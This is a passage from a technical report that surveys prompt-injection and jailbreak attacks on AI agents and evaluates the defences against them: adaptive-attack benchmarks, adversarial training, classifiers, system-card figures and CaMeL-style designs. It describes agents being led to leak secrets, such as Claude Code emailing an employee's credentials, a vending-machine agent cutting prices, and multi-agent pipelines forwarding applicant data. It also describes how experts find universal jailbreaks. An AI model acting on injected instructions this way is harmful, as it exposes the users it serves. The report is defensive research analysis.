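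*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used a benchmark to measure the effect of letting the attacker learn. In its 21 scenarios, the model does work such as drafting replies to support tickets or helping with code while holding a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time.

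When only the first round counted, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%, also for 945 contests, so they probably revised the scoring between the two versions. Across all three defenders, the success rate rose as follows:

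| Rounds allowed | Contests won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

If each round had succeeded independently at the first-round rate, the success rate after 15 rounds would have been about 4.7%, well below the actual 11.4%. This comparison is uncertain because the first-round rate is based on only three successes. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence. Attackers with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and none of 36 when they could not. Two of the 13 wins are debatable because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still clear without them.

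Part of the rise from round to round comes from how Jain and colleagues built the benchmark. They revised scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed gradually over several rounds, and scenarios chosen differently might have shown a smaller rise. The models also had no real tools, so a successful attack produced a forbidden output but did not, for example, send an email.

Success rates also depended on the attacker. Opus won between 14% and 21% of its contests against each defender, while GPT-5.4 won between 3% and 7%. A company that tested its assistant only against GPT-5.4 could have concluded that the assistant was several times safer than it really was. Together, the three attackers found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best attacker found alone, but they took part in three times as many contests.

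In another experiment, Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds too. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. An email assistant that handles each message in a fresh session would not have this advantage, because it could not tell that a stranger had already sent variations of the same request.

### Would a real attacker have all this?

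The automated attackers in the study of 12 defences had advantages that an outsider attacking by email usually lacks. They used a strong language model, had hundreds of attempts and received the detector's confidence score after each one. An outsider may get no feedback, and the company may block them after a few suspicious messages. A defence that fails in the laboratory could therefore still work well in practice.

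Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, as cryptography does, but breaking good cryptography takes more computing power than anyone has. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not comparably secure. They leave to future research how efficiently an attacker could break these defences.

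This is good evidence against a vendor's claim to have stopped prompt injection. It is less useful to a company with a limited security budget, which might be satisfied with a defence that made an attack take a week instead of a minute. For such a company, the number of queries an attack needs matters more than its final success rate.

The defences seem to add little work for an automated attacker. For the scenarios that the search attack eventually broke, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 13 with no defence, 21 with the Prompt Guard 2 detector and 46 with the PIGuard detector. These medians leave out the scenarios that the search failed to break, so they understate the effort somewhat. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents another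 defence, allows its own test attacker 200 evaluations for each case, which looks reasonable by this measure.

Attackers do not seem to need the detector's confidence score either. The people in the competition never saw it and still succeeded in every scenario. They could, however, watch the agent at work. The stranger cannot do that on the victim's computer, but he may be able to set up a copy of the assistant and watch that.

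A copy of the target helps an attacker only if it resembles the original. Jain and colleagues recorded 62 successful sequences of attack inputs and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model that had originally failed, but in only 12% against the other two models. A company may therefore gain some protection by not announcing which model it uses. This protection is unreliable, though, because sequences found against GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 72% of trials.

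Defensive design can also make a real difference against attackers who adapt. Jain and colleagues ran an open competition in which entrants all used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote their own software around it. Attackers had up to ten rounds. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against the best defender and 32.2% against the worst, and a team's security was almost unrelated to how well its software handled harmless requests. Some contests failed for technical reasons, but the gap is still 24 percentage points when the two teams with the most failures are excluded. Most companies would be glad to have the lower rate, although a persistent attacker would still get through.

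Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them a useful but limited part of a defence. They don't advise companies to remove them. Both sides can therefore accept that a detector reduces the number of successful attacks. The remaining dispute is over how many real attackers are patient enough to get around it, which a laboratory test cannot measure.

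### What a test can establish

A single genuine success shows that an attacker can break a defence, but a test with no successes shows only that those particular attacks failed. In one scenario, Jain and colleagues had models try to get a rejected conference paper accepted using forged reviewer scores. Opus resisted in all 60 contests of a larger follow-up, but the true success rate could still be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the attackers tested. A better attacker could succeed far more often, just as the attack success rate against MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0% to 89% when the attacks changed.

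The length of a test also affects its result. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker sent ten messages per round to extract three secrets from a system prompt. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for checking AI systems. After 25 rounds, no defence had leaked all three secrets, although some had started to leak. All five defences that relied on a model to recognise or resist the attacks failed between rounds 39 and 277. The attacker usually made almost no progress for a long time and then succeeded suddenly, so a tester could not have predicted the failures from the earlier rounds.

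A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt had no leaks in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.) They conclude that ordinary program code should enforce security. This is sensible advice, but the test is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the scoring software looked for the same text as the filter did. If the model had revealed a secret in an altered form, the answer would have passed the filter and the scoring software would have recorded no leak, so a result of zero was almost guaranteed.

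One of the study's results also weakens its claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but the highest score was too low to include even one complete secret. Each of these defences had failed badly by itself within 2,770 messages. The combination resisted attack far better than its individual defences did, at least against this attacker and by this scoring method. Zhan and colleagues did not test this kind of combination.

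New attackers can also make old test results obsolete, even if nobody has changed the defence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, then built an attacker from a group of software agents that share notes and compare their best attempts. It got even models that had seemed robust to follow injected instructions, and it succeeded more often when a more capable model ran the agents.

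Kurakin and colleagues switched off the external filters that normally protect Gemini, so their results describe the models and not Google's finished products. The injected instructions also asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so the tests don't measure a model's ability to recognise and refuse dangerous actions, which would protect the user in practice.

They also point out that tests like these are hard to repeat. Most research groups do not release their adaptive attackers, because criminals could use them, so other people cannot run the same attacks on a new model. A company that wants to test its assistant this way usually has to build an attacker or hire people to attack it. A fixed set of attacks is free to download, and many companies will keep using one for that reason alone.

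Nasr and colleagues say that testers should try as hard as possible to break a defence, but that testing can never prove it robust. Stronger assurance has to come from how the system works. They left out defences in which the agent decides on its steps before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. An email can't add a step to a plan that the agent has already fixed. But if an employee asks the agent to answer whatever needs an answer, it can't plan the task until it has read the mail.

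## Safeguards built by the model developers

An email assistant that has to read the mail before it can plan its work depends heavily on how its model reacts to a hostile message. The company using the assistant has little control over this, because another company trained the model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models mainly by training them to ignore instructions in tool output and by running classifiers on their inputs and outputs.

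### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a language model built to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company wanted an automated attacker because existing red-teaming methods did not scale and because its latest models scored too well on common robustness tests for those tests to be very informative.

GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time, as The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes. For the email assistant, one round would go roughly like this:

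1. The training software gives a defending model a simulated inbox and a task, such as summarising the morning's mail.
2. GPT-Red writes a message meant to make the model do something else, such as send a file to an outsider.
3. The defending model reads the mail and acts. GPT-Red receives the result and can try another message.
4. The software rewards GPT-Red if the attack worked. It rewards the defending model if that model resisted the attack and also finished the summary.
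5. The software adjusts the weights of both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely, and the next round begins.

The defending model must finish its task, because otherwise it could learn to ignore all mail, which would stop every injection but make the assistant useless. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scores for general ability and unnecessary refusals did not change.

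MetaSecAlign, one of the defences that failed against adaptive attacks, also relied on training with examples of attacks. OpenAI's method is more demanding because GPT-Red's attacks change as the defending models improve. The models could still learn to resist only GPT-Red and remain weak against other attackers, so their wider resistance depends heavily on how good GPT-Red is.

GPT-Red seems to be very good at attacking models. In scenarios it had not been trained on, it succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human red-teamers succeeded in a small share. OpenAI also tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, offer an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

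Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against these attacks. One technique that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time worked on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest jobs of this kind, but it takes place before release and doesn't add a separate check that would delay the processing of each email.

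### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's best-known classifiers defend against jailbreaks, especially universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The developers write a "constitution" that lists categories of harmful and permissible content. They use it to generate many artificial training examples, which they then vary. They also add a large pool of harmless text to keep false alarms down. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

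Two classifiers are trained on this material. The input classifier checks what the user typed, including any attempts to get around the output classifier. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The output classifier had a weakness, because it examined the answer by itself, and an answer can look harmless to a reader who has not seen the question. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore introduced an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the whole conversation. They reduced its cost in two ways:

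- **A cascade.** As in Code Shield, a cheap first check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. A false alarm at the first stage costs one extra check and doesn't cause a refusal, so the developers can set a low threshold.
- **Linear probes.** These compute a weighted sum, like the simple detector in Reflex-Guard, but from the main model's internal activations. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little work.

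The finished system uses a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier that Perez and Sharma used as their baseline. A cascade could achieve this if, for example, the first stage used 1% as much compute as the full check and passed on 1.5% of exchanges, for a total of 2.5%. The comparison does not measure how much compute the classifiers add to running the model itself.

The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate should be about 0.05% or lower. That is far lower than the 1% false-positive rate at which Liu compared detectors for agents, although dangerous subjects are probably easier to recognise than instructions hidden in ordinary business records.

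In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is strong evidence against universal jailbreaks, but an attack that got detailed answers to five of the eight would also have counted as unsuccessful. In February 2026, a month after the paper, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

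Like the content filters described earlier, these classifiers do little to protect the email assistant from hostile mail. Anthropic has separate safeguards against prompt injection. When it tested them on agents that use a web browser, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic gives these attack success rates, as a share of all attacks:

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
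|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the new ones stopped more than 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Classifiers outside the model can therefore add a lot of protection to the model's own training, but buyers can't assume that they do.

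For the later Opus 5, Anthropic reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with a feature called Auto Mode, and an attack success rate of 3.7% without it. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Given the sample size, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios at the 95% confidence level, and a different attacker might do better.

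### What the system cards report

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks.

The smaller GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If ten attack emails reached the assistant each day and the test rates applied, one would succeed about every 48 days with Astra and every three or four days with GPT-6 Sol. A company that chooses the smaller model would therefore give up much of the improvement. These intervals are only illustrations, because the rates come from OpenAI's test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points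 out that such rates are not probabilities of a breach in real use.

The security company Gray Swan runs a separate test of indirect injection, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published. The table shows attack success rates. The Gray Swan columns give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

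| Model | OpenAI's own test, per attack | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% | – |

The three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders on OpenAI's own test and Gray Swan's, with Luna the most robust on the first and the least robust on the second. This may be because OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both training and testing, so its test partly measures how well a model has learned to resist that one attacker. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI guards against this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it did not use to generate training data.

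Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol also looks smaller on Gray Swan's test. Attackers succeeded about a third as often against Astra in that test, compared with about an eighteenth as often in OpenAI's own. The two results are not directly comparable, because Gray Swan's rate covers 15 attempts and OpenAI's is per attack. But converting Gray Swan's figures into rates per attempt, on the rough assumption that attempts are independent, still gives a reduction by a factor of only about 3.5, which is real progress but considerably less than OpenAI's test suggests.

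GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two companies evidently used different attacks or settings. This makes Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% hard to compare. Opus 5 is probably more robust, because its rate was a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's in the same test, while Astra's was about a third. Anthropic published a comparison that its own model won, but it doesn't seem to have exaggerated OpenAI's weakness, since OpenAI reported a higher rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than Anthropic did.

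OpenAI's version of the test used a static set of 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had collected by April 2026, months before Astra's release. Models that resisted nearly all static attacks were still vulnerable to Kurakin and colleagues' automated attacker.

Results for Google's models are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat's comparison shows that Google publishes a model card and a separate safety report, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta differ in which tests they disclose. OpenAI's main test for GPT-5.5 covered connections to other services, but the company has since dropped it because recent models do too well on it. An older Gray Swan test gives some indication of how Google compares. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both of which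 are now out of date.

### One attempt and a hundred

Anthropic reports a particularly low attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.7. According to its *How we contain Claude across products*, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and the rate rose to around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the formula used earlier would give 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

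The real figure is lower than independent attempts would give, which is surprising because an attacker who learns from failures should do better. Rounding could explain this gap, but other published results show the same pattern with gaps too large for rounding to explain. Here, "roughly 0.1%" might mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give between 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 independent attempts.

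| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |

The most likely explanation is that a model's weaknesses are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 1.25% of the time in eight scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 92. The average is 0.1% per attempt, and after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in 5.7% of scenarios, close to Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7. But if a company's assistant resembles one of the eight weak scenarios, an attacker has about a 72% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

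Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 show how much an attack's success can depend on the application. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards, as VentureBeat reports. Neither result may apply to an email assistant, for example, so a company should look for results from a similar application before relying on an average.

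Robustness has still improved quickly. After 100 attempts, the attacker's success rate was 63% against Opus 4.5 and 5–6% against Opus 4.7, two versions later. Gray Swan's tests may have changed between the two, but only a very large change could explain the whole drop.

### How long experts need for a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures jailbreak protection by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is more informative than recording whether they find one, because the Institute had found one in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

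UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares expert attempts to bypass the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The experts took ten minutes to bypass the earlier model's safeguards using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours on the later model, for which they had to invent a new jailbreak. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

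A fortyfold increase in six months is impressive, but it comes from two models and one heavily defended subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the Institute's red team, reports that experts needed from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak the latest models, depending on the developer. For requests that developers had defended less heavily, they needed only about ten minutes. A model can therefore appear very secure in its system card and still produce abusive text for users who make a small effort to get it.

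More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attacks. The Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks and found that differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes the variation mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

In 2026, the Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, so the shorter time does not mean that protection had weakened. It may even mean that OpenAI had extended strong protection beyond biology. The same article describes the experts using software to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until one worked. As software takes over more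 of this work, hours of expert time will become a less useful measure of the resources an attack requires.

The non-profit FAR.AI measures cost in dollars. In July 2026, it combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

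| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

This is consistent with the Institute's finding that every leading model has serious gaps, because FAR.AI used known techniques, which developers can prepare for, while the Institute's experts look for new ones. FAR.AI's results are good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had dealt with the published attacks and that the developers of the other two models had not, although the methods for doing so were available. The results also suggest that one developer's careful work does little to stop a determined criminal, who can take the same request to a weaker model.

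### Where the protection is weakest

Most figures on developers' safeguards come from the developers themselves, though FAR.AI and the Institute are exceptions. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from five companies with no outer safeguards in place. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, spreading attacks over a conversation instead of a single message raised the success rate from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

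Cisco calls these attacks prompt injection, but they include attempts to make a model produce hate speech, which this report classes as jailbreaks. Cisco also sells protection that works outside the model, so it has an interest in concluding that protection has to move there. Still, single-message results are a poor guide to how a model will hold up in a long conversation. Against Amazon's Nova models, the longer attacks were less successful than the single-message ones.

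Developers have begun to work on common measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the scale until the Forum has considered comments, which are due by 21 December 2026. The scale would help developers decide which jailbreak to fix first, but buyers could not use it to determine which model is safer.

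Outer classifiers also apply only to people who have to use the model through them. Anthropic releases one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable has additional safeguards against some high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has different ones. Anthropic can decide who gets which form because the model runs on servers it controls.

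A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of its safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can switch off the classifiers and, as the UK Institute notes, cheaply undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The developer can't fix copies already downloaded. The Institute has seen some early success with leaving harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

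If the email assistant runs on an open-weight model, the company has to choose and run its own classifiers, with all the difficulties of choosing a detector described earlier. It has no reason to switch them off, because it wants to stop injections. An attacker can also download the same model and use its weights to search for an attack, as Zhan and colleagues did.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

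OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Even after its later results, OpenAI does not rely on the model alone. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside model alignment. OpenAI's system card for Astra calls the direct injection test "saturated", which means that the test can no longer measure much improvement, though the attack may still work in some cases.

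Anthropic is similarly cautious. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company considers even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk. In its engineering post, Anthropic says protection in the model "will never be 100% effective", because training and classifiers influence an agent's behaviour without limiting what it can do. Both companies' caution carries some weight because they would benefit commercially from claiming to have solved the problem. Schneier on Security agrees that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

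An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows one reason for the caution. An internal red-teamer sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine instructions with a request to copy the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Training to distrust tool output did not apply because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic says that a classifier had nothing unusual to catch and that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

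## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Detectors and safety training are meant to stop a model from following instructions in a hostile email. Other defences are designed on the assumption that some of these emails will succeed, and they limit what the agent can do afterwards. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

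### CaMeL step by step

Suppose the employee tells her assistant to send the March figures to the auditor, whose address is in his last email. An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do next while the email's text was still in its token sequence. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing this work between two models. A planner receives the employee's request and can call tools, but never reads the email. A reader processes the email but cannot call tools. It stores the address in a variable, which the planner can pass on without seeing its contents.

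Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. A hostile email cannot add a step to the plan, but it can make the reader return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the figures there exactly as planned. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, to close the gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the auditor's figures, the steps would be:

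1. The planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the auditor's last email, has the reader extract the address, fetches the file and sends it.
2. The interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. A value computed from another value inherits its tags. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted even if the reader extracted it correctly.
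4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might always allow fetching mail but allow sending only to known addresses. If the auditor's address is not a known one, the interpreter asks the employee.

The design also helps with privacy, because the company that runs the planner never receives the mail. The reader's job is easier, so a smaller model on the employee's own computer may be able to do it.

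### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the protection more exactly. Let u be the user's request and d the untrusted data that the tools return. The planner writes a program P from u alone, and running P on d produces the agent's tool calls, P(d). The data can affect the calls only in ways that the program already provides for, a property called control-flow integrity. The policies also limit the values in each call, such as who may receive private data.

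This still leaves an attacker some influence. If the program forwards urgent messages to the finance director and files the rest, a stranger can get a message forwarded by making it look urgent. Preventing this would require stopping untrusted data from having any effect on the agent's actions or answers, which would make the agent of little use for reading mail.

CaMeL also does little against false information. If the employee asks whether a supplier has changed its bank details, a hostile email can make the reader give a wrong answer, and the policy has no dangerous tool call to block. An injection can also alter the text of a message the assistant was going to send anyway, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out for similar designs. Benchmark scores can hide this weakness. In 20 of AgentDojo's 949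 attacked tasks, the attacker only wants a certain sentence in the final answer. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) leaves these 20 out of its attack success rates because its own defence does not cover them.

The guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy. In Anthropic's exercise, where an employee pasted in a prompt from an email, CaMeL's planner would have written the attacker's instructions into the program. A policy might still have stopped the credentials from leaving the company, but only if somebody had written one for that case.

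Peters-Gill and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that the interpreter can miss a dependency when an untrusted condition determines whether the program changes a value. The value then keeps a trusted tag it should have lost.

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an injection in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of three agents, each with its own CaMeL but no policies, to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as data, but then put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole text as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with an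 interpreter that enforces the separation.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran its 949 attacked tasks on five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels added. They used no policies in this test either, so the fixed plan alone stopped nearly all of these attacks. *AgentArmor* (2025), which presents a rival defence, also reports a 0% attack success rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

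These attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. Testing such a model on static attacks can therefore reveal CaMeL's drawbacks but not any added protection. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the March figures are missing from the usual folder, an ordinary agent can look in another one, but an agent with CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allowed for it.

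Small models do much worse. Xu and colleagues ran AgentDojo on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. They compared CaMeL with three other defences in which the agent's model also writes something for code to enforce. The model writes a list of permitted tool calls in Progent, a graph of planned calls in IPIGuard, and a planned sequence with a checklist of arguments in DRIFT.

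| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |

CaMeL cut successful attacks by more than 99%, but agents using it completed less than half as many tasks. With one model, 68% of runs produced no program that the interpreter could execute. These failures are safe because the agent does nothing. Progent's failures are more dangerous because a badly written list can permit the attacker's call. Inaction also explains some of the good security results. With DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks under attack.

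CapLite, which Xu and colleagues developed themselves, does not let the model write any rules. Before the agent reads any data, the planner lists every action that changes something. Program code then allows an action only if the recipient, amount or other critical value appears word for word in the user's request. This is easy to check and takes little compute. However, an employee who writes "the auditor" instead of the auditor's address will have to answer a follow-up question, and the overall completion rate is hardly better than CaMeL's.

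CaMeL roughly triples the cost of running the model. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. In Xu and colleagues' test, the total was 3.3 times as high. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing programs, rewriting them after errors and calling the reader.

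### Adaptive attacks on these designs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL, against an adaptive attacker. Software revised each injection over six rounds, using only the number of times each version had succeeded as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against the PIGuard detector rose from zero with static attacks to 28.0% with adaptive ones. It rose from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement while the agent runs, and reached 7.7% against Progent.

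CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence on four of the five models. Rewording an injection does not help against CaMeL because its interpreter does not work by recognising attacks. The same is true of ROPE, which blocks a tool call when a sensitive value in it comes from untrusted content. ROPE reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most seven percentage points on the main benchmark, although several of the researchers who ran the test also developed ROPE.

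These results depend on correct policies. An attacker who knew the design would look for gaps in the policy or harm that it permits, but AutoDojo's attacker did not know which defence it faced. Ma and colleagues also left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which involve email and calendars, because the models they tested struggled with the long documents. The test therefore provides little direct evidence about email assistants.

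The designs can also fail on less predictable work. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents built on two models completed fewer than 7% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% with no defence. Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because someone would first have had to write extensive policies, but the benchmark's developers report that agents with CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

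Attacks are most likely to succeed when the user lets outside content decide what the agent does. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, static attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user told the agent to follow whatever some outside content said, and in 43.3% when the request spelled out everything. The first figure comes from only four user tasks. Progent and DRIFT held the rate to 11% or less for every kind of request, largely because they often limited the agent to reading when the request left the decision to outside content. An assistant restricted in this way might be safe but unable to reply if the employee asked it to answer whatever needed an answer.

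### Tracking readers and writers

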